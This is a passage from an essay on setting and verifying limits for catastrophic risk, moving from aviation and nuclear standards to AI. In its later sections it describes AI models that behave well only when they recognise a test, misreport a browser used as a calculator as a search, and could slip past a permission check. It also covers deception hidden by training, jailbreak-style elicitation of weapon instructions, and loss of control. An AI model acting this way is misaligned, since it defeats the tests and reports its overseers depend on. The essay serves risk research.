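Thorstad's sums are expected values, which average over all the ways the future could go. Humanity will get only one of those futures, and the average can be high even when ruin is almost certain.

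In a hypothetical bet, a gambler stakes everything each round, with a 90% chance of gaining 20% and a 10% chance of losing it all. The average gain is 8% per round, since 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. If 10,000 people start with $100 each and play 50 rounds, their expected average wealth at the end is about $4,700. But only about 52 would have any money left, roughly $910,000 each.

The average would be a good guide if the players pooled their money after each round and divided it equally, because the winners would then replenish the losers' money. Humanity, like a gambler playing alone, has nobody to pool with.

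The physicist Ole Peters based a wider criticism of economics on this gap in *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (2019). A process is ergodic if the average over a long time for one participant equals the average over many participants at one moment. In Peters's example, a fair coin increases a player's wealth by 50% on heads and reduces it by 40% on tails. Expected wealth grows by 5% per toss. But one head and one tail multiply a player's wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so over a long run a typical player loses about 5% per toss. If each player starts with $100, expected wealth after 100 tosses is about $13,000 per player, but the median player has 52 cents and about 14% of players have more than they started with. Peters argued that people should maximise the growth rate of their own wealth over time, and that economists went wrong by averaging over possible outcomes instead.

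Jason Doctor, Peter Wakker and Tong Wang replied in *Economists' Views on the Ergodicity Problem* (2020) that expected-utility theory doesn't assume ergodicity. The theory has always ranked gambles by the probability-weighted average of their outcomes' utility, rather than by expected money. A person whose utility rises with the logarithm of wealth would also refuse Peters's coin toss. For gambles that multiply wealth, maximising expected log wealth and maximising long-run growth are the same rule. Paul Samuelson argued in the 1970s that people with other attitudes to risk have no reason to follow that rule, however long they play.

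The reply seems right about expected-utility theory, but Peters's warning still applies to anyone who judges a risky system by its average result. Neither approach alone sets a limit for irreversible failures. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the growth rule would forbid almost any activity with even a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing everything. Expected-utility theory can give a limit, but only after someone decides how bad ruin is compared with other outcomes.

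### Aircraft and industrial safety systems

Regulators in other industries have made such decisions, but the units they use are easy to confuse. The best-known number is aviation's 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, recommends that each catastrophic "failure condition" should have an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. A catastrophic condition is one that would cause multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aeroplane. The average covers the whole operating life of every aeroplane of the type, and the aim is for the condition never to occur on any of them.

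In the 1960s, British regulators working on Concorde estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused roughly 10% of them. They concluded that these systems should cause fewer than one severe accident per 10 million hours. Checking that total directly was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the total, which produced the limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

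A fleet of 1,000 aeroplanes that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years accumulates 90 million hours. A single failure condition at the limit would have an 8.6% chance of occurring at least once in those hours. If all 100 conditions were at the limit, the expected number of accidents would be nine. The FAA cautions that its numbers are not accident-rate goals and that meeting them is not enough to show compliance. It also requires that no single failure, however improbable, cause a catastrophe, and it counts failures with a common cause as a single failure.

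IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) and uses two scales for them, depending on how often a safety function is needed. A low-demand function, such as an emergency shutdown, is rarely needed, and its scale gives the probability that it fails when it is. A high-demand or continuous function works often or all the time, and its scale gives dangerous failures per hour. The bands below come from IEC (1997). *Functional Safety and IEC 61508* (Lundteigen) gives the same bands from the 2010 edition and puts the boundary between low and high demand at one demand a year.

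| Level | Low demand: chance of failure per demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The columns differ by a factor of 10,000, roughly the number of hours in a year. Multiplying a low-demand figure by the number of demands converts it into an accident rate, as Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* (2025) explains. At one demand a year, the two columns give nearly the same accident rate, but at one demand every ten years, a low-demand function has about a tenth as many accidents as a continuous function of the same level. Readers therefore need to know how often the function is needed, as well as its SIL, to tell how often people will get hurt.

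For missions during which nobody can make repairs, the IEC text also allows the target rate to be calculated by dividing the permitted chance of failure by the length of the mission. For 1% over ten years this gives 1.14 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, in the SIL 2 band, which is slightly lower than the exact rate because the rule leaves out the logarithm. If 1,000 copies share that 1%, the target for each is 1.14 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is below the bottom of the scale. The standard forbids targets below 10⁻⁹ per hour for a single safety system, because the IEC considered that the limit of what relatively complex systems could achieve. It allows a lower figure for two or more sufficiently independent systems combined.

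The IEC accepts that engineers can check these targets by calculation only for hardware failures, such as a worn-out valve. For systematic faults, such as mistakes in design or software, it relies on qualitative methods and judgement. Most AI failures are much closer to systematic faults, so a developer that quoted a SIL for a model's behaviour would be applying the scale to failures for which the IEC did not think calculation worked.

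### Astronauts and the atmosphere

NASA accepts much higher risks for its astronauts. For commercial flights to the International Space Station, it limits the chance of death or serious injury to 1 in 270 for a 210-day mission, including launch and re-entry, according to Space.com's *NASA Expects Commercial Crew Providers to Achieve Safety Requirements*. For the first two Artemis Moon landings, Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk* (2026) gives thresholds of about 1 in 40 for operations at the Moon and 1 in 30 for the whole mission. These limits apply to each mission, so the total risk grows with the number of missions. The chance of at least one accident in ten missions is 3.6% at 1 in 270 per mission and 29% at 1 in 30.

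Astronauts volunteer and know the odds. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, estimated in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969) that the public accepts about a thousand times as much risk from voluntary activities as from involuntary ones. Nuclear regulators set stricter limits because those limits protect people who never agreed to the danger. British regulators consider a member of the public's yearly risk of death from a nuclear plant unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

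The strictest historical limit is also the least certain. Some scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, worried that a bomb might set off a fusion reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* traces the limit to a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, based on her interview with the physicist Arthur Compton. According to Buck, Compton decided that the project should go ahead only if the chance of this was below three in a million. News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, an archived news report, says of the same interview that Compton approved the test after calculating odds of slightly less than one in three million. That number is about nine times smaller than Buck's and is an estimate rather than a limit.

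Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical work, denied that there had been any such probability: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." The project's calculations showed that, at any temperature, the reaction would lose energy faster than it produced it. Compton's figure is a weak precedent for a numerical limit because the scientists' assurance came from a physical argument that the failure could not happen, and nobody has such an argument for advanced AI.

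### Numbers proposed for AI

Researchers who propose limits for AI mostly borrow them from these industries. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a leading AI textbook, starts from nuclear power. In the newspaper article *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he argues that if one in ten million per year is an acceptable chance of a meltdown, then an acceptable chance of extinction is between one in 100 million and one in a billion. Koch, in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, also reports one in 100 million for extinction, but gives one in a million per year for a meltdown.

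If Russell's limit of one in 100 million is also annual, the total rate for all the AI in the world must stay below 1.1 × 10⁻¹² per hour. With a million copies that could each cause extinction independently, each copy's rate would have to be below 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁸ per hour, almost a billion times stricter than the lowest target in IEC 61508. If all the copies would fail from the same causes, the limit per copy would be 1.1 × 10⁻¹² per hour, still about 900 times stricter than that target.

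Russell adds that current systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. This implies a risk of about 0.1% a year, which matches a 10% risk spread evenly over a century. The article also quotes company heads' estimates of the chance that AI causes catastrophic harm, which are 10% from Google's Sundar Pichai, 20% from Elon Musk and 25% from Anthropic's Dario Amodei. We can't use these estimates to calculate how far AI exceeds an annual limit on extinction risk, because the article gives no period for them and catastrophic harm includes more than extinction.

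*A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, written by a former ExxonMobil engineer and published by MIRI, makes a similar comparison with the oil industry. The engineer writes that well-run US refineries routinely accept, at most, roughly a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of a single death from any one source. In a 2023 survey, AI experts gave median estimates of 5% to 10% for human extinction from AI. The engineer acknowledges that the survey figure covers a whole field and not one project in one year, but argues that even a risk several orders of magnitude lower would far exceed what a mature industry tolerates. MIRI is a research institute whose leaders want to stop the development of superintelligence.

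Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, has asked companies to calculate a "Compton constant", an estimate of the probability that they would lose control of a superintelligent system. His request does not set a maximum acceptable probability.

### What companies and regulators have set

In 2024, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to define thresholds for intolerable risk. Most have used capability thresholds, which trigger safeguards once a model can do something dangerous. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies on how well they define the risk they will tolerate. Almost all scored below 10%, and the best, Meta, scored 22%. None gave its tolerance as a product of severity and probability. xAI came close to a numerical tolerance for misuse, with a threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism.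 This threshold defines how severe an event must be to count, but xAI didn't state what probability of such an event it would accept. It set no tolerance for loss of control.

Many companies also judge "marginal risk", the risk a model adds to some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) criticises them for using inconsistent baselines. Small additions also accumulate. If ten companies each release five models, and each release adds 0.02 percentage points to the chance of an irreversible disaster, every release looks negligible, but together they add one percentage point. If each company also counts its competitors' models as part of the baseline, none of them will measure the total.

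The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce the remaining risk to a level "judged to be acceptable", but gives no number. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that no major jurisdiction has set acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI, and calls for choosing them through public deliberation. It adds that some situations where AI is replacing human instinct, such as emergency triage, have neither an agreed failure rate nor an accident record from which to derive one.

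*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) likewise calls for regulators to set the tolerance through democratic processes, and proposes eventually expressing it as probability times severity. That product can be the same for a rare total loss and for frequent small losses, as with the agents' safety score described earlier, so a regulator would need a separate limit on the probability of total loss.

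### Unverifiable estimates and missing benefits

Critics doubt that numerical limits would restrain anyone. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI developers use the language of safety engineering to describe thresholds that are speculative or impossible to verify, which gives only an appearance of safety. NASA's experience supports some of this scepticism. According to GAO, the US Congress's watchdog, NASA documented in August 2019 that Boeing's Starliner capsule met the 1 in 270 requirement. In 2024, after thruster failures on the capsule's first crewed flight, NASA judged it too risky for its astronauts and brought it home empty. Any estimate of the risk of AI takeover would rest on far weaker data than NASA had on thrusters.

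Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, also consider estimates of AI risk highly unreliable, and they warn that a strict limit would reward companies for producing artificially low estimates. They still want companies to set risk limits. They propose that a company first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which capabilities would push the risk above that level and which safeguards would bring it back down. In day-to-day decisions, the company would test for those capabilities rather than rely mainly on the risk estimate. They argue that choosing the limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide that a result is acceptable after seeing it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests using subjective probabilities where experts can't agree on a likelihood, which would at least record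 how uncertain they are.

A limit can be useful even if testing can never show that a system meets it. For example, a limit of a 1% chance of failure over ten years makes it clear that expanding a fleet a hundredfold requires stronger evidence, and that 50 small increases in risk may add up to more than anyone would have accepted as a total.

The other objection is that a limit on harm alone ignores what people lose by staying below it. Suppose an AI system would prevent a million deaths from disease in the coming year but carries some chance of killing all 8 billion people. If we count only expected deaths among people alive today, the system prevents more deaths than it causes as long as the chance of extinction is below 1 in 8,000. That threshold is 12,500 times as high as Russell's one in 100 million.

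If Ord is right that humanity can reach lasting security, counting future generations would make the acceptable risk much lower. In Thorstad's constant-risk model, it would be only somewhat lower. Anyone who objects to risking everyone's life because the benefits outweigh the harms on average would also choose a lower limit. Koessler and colleagues say that before setting a threshold, someone must decide, among other things, how to weigh harms against benefits. They consider regulators the most legitimate people to decide this, since the companies collect much of the profit while everyone else shares the risk.

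## Gathering evidence about a failure that has never happened

Operators learn how often a repairable failure happens by running the system and counting. The archive agent in the earlier model crashes once per 500 running hours, so one copy crashes about 17 times a year. After 100 crashes the operator knows the rate to within about 10%, because the relative standard error is one divided by the square root of the count. After each repair, the agent runs again and can add another failure to the data.

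A failure that ends the process happens only once, and by then it is too late to use the information. Until then, the number of observed failures is zero, whether the true rate is one per million hours or one per trillion. If each failure is final only for the system or person it affects, we can still estimate the rate by counting failures across a fleet. If a failure would be final for everyone, all the evidence has to come from something other than the failure itself.

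### The rule of three

The simplest evidence is a long run without failures. Suppose a system completes n independent trials, each with the same unknown chance p of failure, and none of them fails. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with it, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, −ln(1 − p) is very close to p, so taking logarithms gives

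p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n = 2.996/n ≈ 3/n

The rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on a system's failure probability per trial at about 3% after 100 trials without a failure. If the probability were higher than that, 100 trials would all succeed less than 5% of the time. This is a weaker claim than saying there is a 95% chance that the failure probability is below 3%, which would also depend on what people had reason to believe before the trials.

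For a system that runs continuously, T failure-free hours give an upper bound of 3/T failures per hour.

| Failure rate to demonstrate | Failure-free hours needed | On one machine | On 10,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 18 minutes |
| 1 per million hours | 3 million | 340 years | 12.5 days |
| 1 per billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 34 years |

Using many machines shortens the wait, but many short runs can't fully replace a long one. Ten thousand AI agents that each run for 18 minutes can't reveal a fault that appears only after an agent has been filling its memory for months. They also won't encounter next year's software or attackers.

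The test is also hard to pass. A system whose true failure rate is exactly at the limit has only a 5% chance of completing it without a failure, and a system with one-tenth that failure rate still fails the test about a quarter of the time. A single failure raises the upper bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

The rule also gives the amount of testing needed to verify the limits in the previous section. To demonstrate that the chance of failure over a whole deployment is at most P, engineers need to test for 3/P times the deployment's total exposure without a failure. With a 1% limit, a company that plans to run 1,000 agents for ten years, or 10,000 agent-years, would first need 300 times that exposure, which is 3 million agent-years without a failure. Permanent reliance on AI would be a single deployment, so nobody could test it 300 times beforehand.

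### Testing software for a billion hours

Aviation engineers faced this problem when computers began to run flight controls. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or about one failure per 10 billion hours. Observing one failure would take an average of 1.14 million years when testing a single copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

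Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to extrapolate from the bugs that testers had already fixed, and found that testing would still take impractically long. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take 340,000 years at ten inputs per second. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

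They found one exception, for systems that rarely have to act but are quick to test. If a system receives one input a day and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, the expected testing time is only 1.3 years. An AI system that makes one important decision a day might qualify, if somebody can also check each answer that quickly.

Redundant systems still need testing. If three versions of a program vote on each output, and each fails independently on one input in a million, two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Engineers can measure how often each version fails, but they calculate the joint failure rate by assuming independence. Butler and Finelli give an example in which each version fails once per 100,000 hours and two fail together once per 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably produce no joint failure, and the engineers might wrongly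 conclude that the versions were independent. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 separately written versions of a program and found that two or more failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict. Developers who use one AI model to check another face the same difficulty, especially if both models learned from similar data.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a prior belief and updates it on the evidence. For an observer who starts with no relevant knowledge, they calculated that after t₀ failure-free hours, the chance of surviving a further t hours is

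t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and about a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. An observer would need to see a billion failure-free hours before giving the system an even chance of lasting a billion more.

### What prior evidence can add

Engineers usually have some relevant knowledge, such as how a system was built, how similar systems performed and what they can prove about its design. Littlewood and Strigini accept all of this as evidence but find that it usually supports only modest claims about reliability.

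A history of success, for instance, is weaker evidence than it seems. If a development method has succeeded in all n of its past uses, and the observer knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a company that has released ten AI models without a disaster, this rule gives an 11/12 chance (about 92%) that the next release also avoids one, which leaves a 1 in 12 chance of disaster. The real risk could be much lower if the company has other evidence of safety. It could also be higher, because the rule treats the releases as alike, and each new model is more capable than those before it.

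Mathematical proof can support much stronger beliefs. Nobody can currently prove that a large language model will never try to delete an archive, but engineers might be able to prove that the model's account cannot issue the command. Littlewood and Strigini warn that proofs can contain errors and that they apply to a formal description of a system, which may differ from the system in use. For example, if a technician gives the account extra permissions, the proof is still correct for the system it describes but no longer applies to the one in use.

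Conservative Bayesian methods make it possible to use such a belief without inventing a full prior. Lorenzo Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo developed one in *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions* (2013). The engineers state only their confidence, θ, that the system has no fault capable of causing the failure. If it does have one, they assume whichever failure rate λ makes the prediction worst. For a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance of failure in the next t hours is then at most the largest value, over all λ, of

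(1 − θ)(e^(−λt₀) − e^(−λ(t₀ + t))) / [θ + (1 − θ)e^(−λt₀)]

With 90% confidence and 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of failure in the next 1,000 hours is at most 2.6%, compared with 50% for the ignorant observer. For the next 100,000 hours, the upper bound is 9.5%, almost the full 10% doubt the engineers started with. Testing greatly improves predictions about a period as long as the test but hardly changes those about a much longer one. For long periods, nearly all the assurance comes from the engineers' initial 90% confidence, so reviewers should spend most of their time on the reasons for it.

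### Waymo's 270 million miles

Some fleets, such as self-driving cars, can build up enough exposure for statistical evidence. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND applied the rule of three to self-driving cars. Americans were dying in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were at least as safe, the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to do that. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the same fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years.

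The first distance is now within reach. Waymo had driven more than 270 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026, up from the 220 million at the end of March given in its previous update (Waymo, 2026). It reports 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse. That works out to about 185 injury crashes, compared with roughly 1,030 for human drivers. A count of 185 has a standard error of only about 7%, so chance can't explain the difference.

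Waymo compares its record with human crash rates on surface streets, and its cars drive only on urban roads that it has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The results are therefore strong evidence about safety on those roads but only weak evidence about safety elsewhere, such as on a snowy country lane.

Waymo's 270 million miles are also much weaker evidence about deaths. At the national rate for human drivers that RAND used, about three deaths would be expected over that distance, too few for a precise comparison. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, including fatal ones. In January 2025, for example, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo car, and a person in another vehicle died. One death in 270 million miles gives a 95% upper bound of about 1.8 deaths per 100 million miles, well above the human rate. It would be reasonable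 to exclude deaths that the software did nothing to cause, but the human rate would need the same exclusion. The national rate is also too lenient a benchmark, because it includes rural roads, which have more deaths per mile than city roads.

The large fall in serious injuries is good indirect evidence that deaths have fallen too, since the same high-speed collisions cause both. This inference could fail if the software had a rare fault that human drivers don't have. Miles driven with earlier versions are also weak evidence about the risk of a faulty update reaching the whole fleet at once.

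### Near misses and precursors

A near miss is an event that could have led to a disaster but didn't. Near misses are more common than disasters, so they provide data earlier. To use them, split the probability into two parts:

chance of disaster = chance of the precursor × chance that the precursor leads to disaster

Engineers can estimate the first part by counting. They usually have to calculate the second from a model of the system.

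Since 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has estimated how close significant events at reactors came to damaging the core. Its analysts take the equipment that failed as given and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed. They classify an event as a precursor if that chance is at least one in a million. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel head of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin lining to hold the pressure. The Commission later estimated the chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000.

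Adding up these chances gives an estimate of the accident rate. Imagine 1,000 reactor-years with no accident, three events that each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming one, and 20 that each had a 1 in 10,000 chance. The sum is 0.005 expected accidents in 1,000 reactor-years, or one per 200,000 reactor-years. The rule of three, applied to the clean record alone, could show only that the rate was below about one per 333 reactor-years.

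If the model behind the estimate leaves out a way for the safeguards to fail together, the analysts will calculate too low a probability for every event, much as happened when the disk-array formula left out unreadable sectors.

Near misses also help only if people report them and act on the reports. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, and the operators noticed after about 20 minutes. Eighteen months later the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. The operators there took more than two hours to stop the leak, and about half the core melted.

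For the archive agent, a useful precursor would be an attempted deletion that a permission check blocks. If the agent tries to delete the archive once per 10,000 hours and the check fails one time in 100, the agent will delete the archive about once per million hours. The operator can measure both rates without losing the archive, by counting attempts and testing the check on a copy. But multiplying them assumes that the check is as reliable during a real attempt as in a test. An agent that finds a way around the check before trying to delete anything would break that assumption and leave no blocked attempts to count. This problem also partly determines whether lesser AI failures would give useful warning of a takeover.

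### Forecasting rare model behaviour

Language models provide another kind of precursor. Given the same prompt many times, a model may refuse 9,999 times and comply once, so researchers can measure a prompt's chance of causing a failure even if they have never seen one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. They used the highest probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest probabilities among many more prompts.

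Jones and colleagues assume that, for the riskiest prompts, −log p follows a power law in the number of prompts. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest has 10⁻⁴. With ten times as many prompts, −log₁₀ p falls by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase, it will be 2.67 for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts and 1.78 for the riskiest of 100,000, which is a probability of about 1.7%. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores, after transforming them so that the power law becomes a straight line.

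Researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, generating 100,000 prompts for each. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler approach that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The method also worked fairly well for power-seeking and self-preservation, but those tests used only multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect what a model would do as an agent.

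Jones and colleagues never forecast more than a thousandfold beyond the test, and they drew the test and deployment prompts from the same source. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, examined what happens when a deployment contains a rare kind of prompt that the test lacks. In one experiment, optimised attacks made up 0.32% of prompts. A test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing no attacks, while a deployment of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. When the test contains none, the fitted line describes only the ordinary prompts. On toxic prompts from real users, the forecast of the highest risk was too low for all eleven models they tested.

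To fix this, they trained the model itself to make the forecast more accurate. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared error about 60-fold. They caution that a model trained this way might lower its risk score without becoming safer, for instance by leaking the password later in its reply, where the score doesn't count it. To check, they sampled 8,064 longer replies from one of the larger models. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them, and the trained model in none.

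Other researchers try to estimate the probability of a rare output directly. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used models small enough to check the estimates by brute force. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs and picked output tokens (words or parts of words) with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then allowed each estimation method 65,536 model runs, too few to estimate those probabilities by ordinary sampling.

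The better methods used importance sampling. Researchers draw inputs from an altered distribution q that makes the rare output more common, then weight each input that produces it by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the input's original probability. If q makes a dangerous input 1,000 times as common, that input counts for a thousandth each time it is drawn. On average this gives the right answer, but only if the search finds inputs that cause the failure. Wu and Hilton also tried fitting a distribution to the model's internal activations and extrapolating into its tail. This doesn't require finding a failure, but it was less accurate in their tests.

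Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that importance sampling often returns an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest outputs, which a developer could mistake for safety. Wu and Hilton had corrected for the zeros with an adjustment that requires the true probabilities, which nobody would know in a real deployment. Parulekar and Liu's method splits the rare event into a series of more common steps, as in precursor analysis. For example, a one-in-a-million event could consist of six steps that each have a one-in-ten chance given the previous step, and a few hundred samples can estimate the chance of each step.

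These experiments involved small models and single tokens, whereas a dangerous plan might take thousands of tokens and many actions. Newer work is closer to practical use. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of a model and reweighting the results. This can estimate harmful-output probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often ten open-weight and two frontier models use extreme amounts of computing resources, using a step-by-step method that doesn't need access to their internals.

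Developers can also test a new model on realistic traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took the openings of real ChatGPT conversations and had an unreleased OpenAI model write the next reply. They used the rate of each kind of misbehaviour in these replies to predict its rate after release. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The worst prediction was for how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. It was 21 times too low, mainly because the test environment differed from the live one.

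The rule of three limits this method as well. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million (the chance is about 10%). Someone also has to recognise the failure. The researchers assumed that their audit would notice any new kind of misbehaviour that occurred at least ten times in roughly 700,000 replies, so they could rule out only new kinds more common than about 1 in 35,000 replies.

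### Hidden failures and recognised tests

Reliability engineers distinguish evident failures, which operators notice in normal use, from hidden ones, which they don't. In an essay published by MIRI, a former refinery engineer gives the example of a driver, who notices a flat tyre at once but a flat spare only when it is needed. In a refinery, a valve that should cut off fuel to a furnace can be stuck open for years without any effect. A malfunction that should have caused an expensive shutdown can then cause a deadly fire.

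Months of smooth operation are no evidence that a rarely used safeguard works. Engineers find hidden failures by testing the safeguard at regular intervals. This works for a safeguard like a valve because it behaves the same way in a test as in an emergency.

An AI model may behave differently in tests than in real use. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own behaviour came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of those from real conversations. The model could therefore tell the difference when asked, but this doesn't show that it always noticed the difference or acted on it. Still, references to being evaluated appeared in its reasoning in 1.2% and 26.8% of cases in two groups of alignment tests, compared with 0.018% in real use.

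The rule of three is misleading for a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test, because the rule holds only if failure is equally likely in tests and in real use. If a model passes a million tests but recognises 99% of them, only the other 10,000 are evidence of how it behaves when it does not detect a test. The upper bound on its failure rate in that situation rises from 3 in a million to 3 in 10,000. If it recognises every test, the results give no bound. Engineers who initially saw a 2% chance that the model would misbehave only outside tests should still see a 2% chance afterwards, because such a model would pass every test, just as a well-behaved one would.

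The engineer in MIRI's essay warns that training a model to pass tests for deception may teach it to deceive more skilfully. If the failure rate falls to zero after such training, developers can't tell from that number whether the model has stopped deceiving or learned to hide it.

Realistic tests help keep a model from recognizing that it is being tested. When Williams and colleagues used real conversations, all three of their measures of test recognition were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in live use. For a model that looks for signs that it is no longer in training, Wu and Hilton suggest defining a distribution of inputs broad enough to give some probability, however small, to everything the model might meet in deployment, then estimating the chance of a catastrophic output on inputs drawn from it. This would need far better estimation methods than anyone has demonstrated.

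### Why survivors always find a clean record

A failure that would kill everyone poses a further problem. People can examine the historical record only if they are alive, so they will find no human extinction in it, whatever the risk was. *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), by Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, analyses this observation selection effect. "Anthropic" here means relating to observers, not the AI company.

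In their simplest model, a catastrophe has a chance P of occurring in some past period, and it wipes out humanity's ancestors with probability Q if it does. The chance that survivors find such a catastrophe in their past is

P(1 − Q) / (1 − PQ)

If a catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening (P) and a 90% chance of killing every observer when it does (Q), only 9% of surviving observers will find one in their past. If they took that 9% as the true frequency, they would underestimate the danger more than fivefold. As Q approaches 100%, almost no survivors will find a catastrophe in their past, however common such catastrophes are. "Anthropic Shadow: Observation Selection Effects and Human Extinction Risks" concludes that people may underestimate threats such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes if they rely on the Earth's own history. Craters on the Moon don't have this bias, because they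 would still exist if an impact on Earth had killed everyone.

One reply is that survival can be evidence even when nobody could have observed anything else. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of 50 marksmen and is still alive after they all fire. He could not have observed his own death, but he has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss.

The same reasoning applies to someone who was alive before a danger began. A person in 1950 might have given equal credence to a yearly human extinction risk of 0.1% and one of 2%. The chance of surviving 75 years is 93% at the lower risk and 22% at the higher, so by 2025 that person's credence in the higher risk should have dropped to about 19%. Treating survival as uninformative would leave it at 50%. Leslie's reasoning seems right for this person, who knew about the danger in advance and could have bet on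 the outcome. Whether it holds for the distant past is less clear, because nobody was there to make a prediction, and philosophers still disagree about how to count one's own existence as evidence.

Another reply is to look for evidence that isn't biased by our having survived. Max Tegmark and Bostrom argued in 2005 that if cosmic disasters often destroyed planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster could reach them. The Earth formed fairly late, so such disasters are probably rarer than one per billion years. In *An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction* (2019), Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used humanity's roughly 200,000-year history to argue that the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. They found that plausible selection effects would not change this bound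 much.

Neither estimate covers AI, which has existed for only a tiny part of that history. Even if survival counts fully as evidence, there have been only four years without a catastrophe since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. By the rule of three, this gives an upper bound of 0.75 catastrophes per year, which is compatible with a yearly chance of about 53%. The bound also assumes constant risk, although the models of 2026 can do far more than those of 2022.

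## Adding ways to recover, and what they cost

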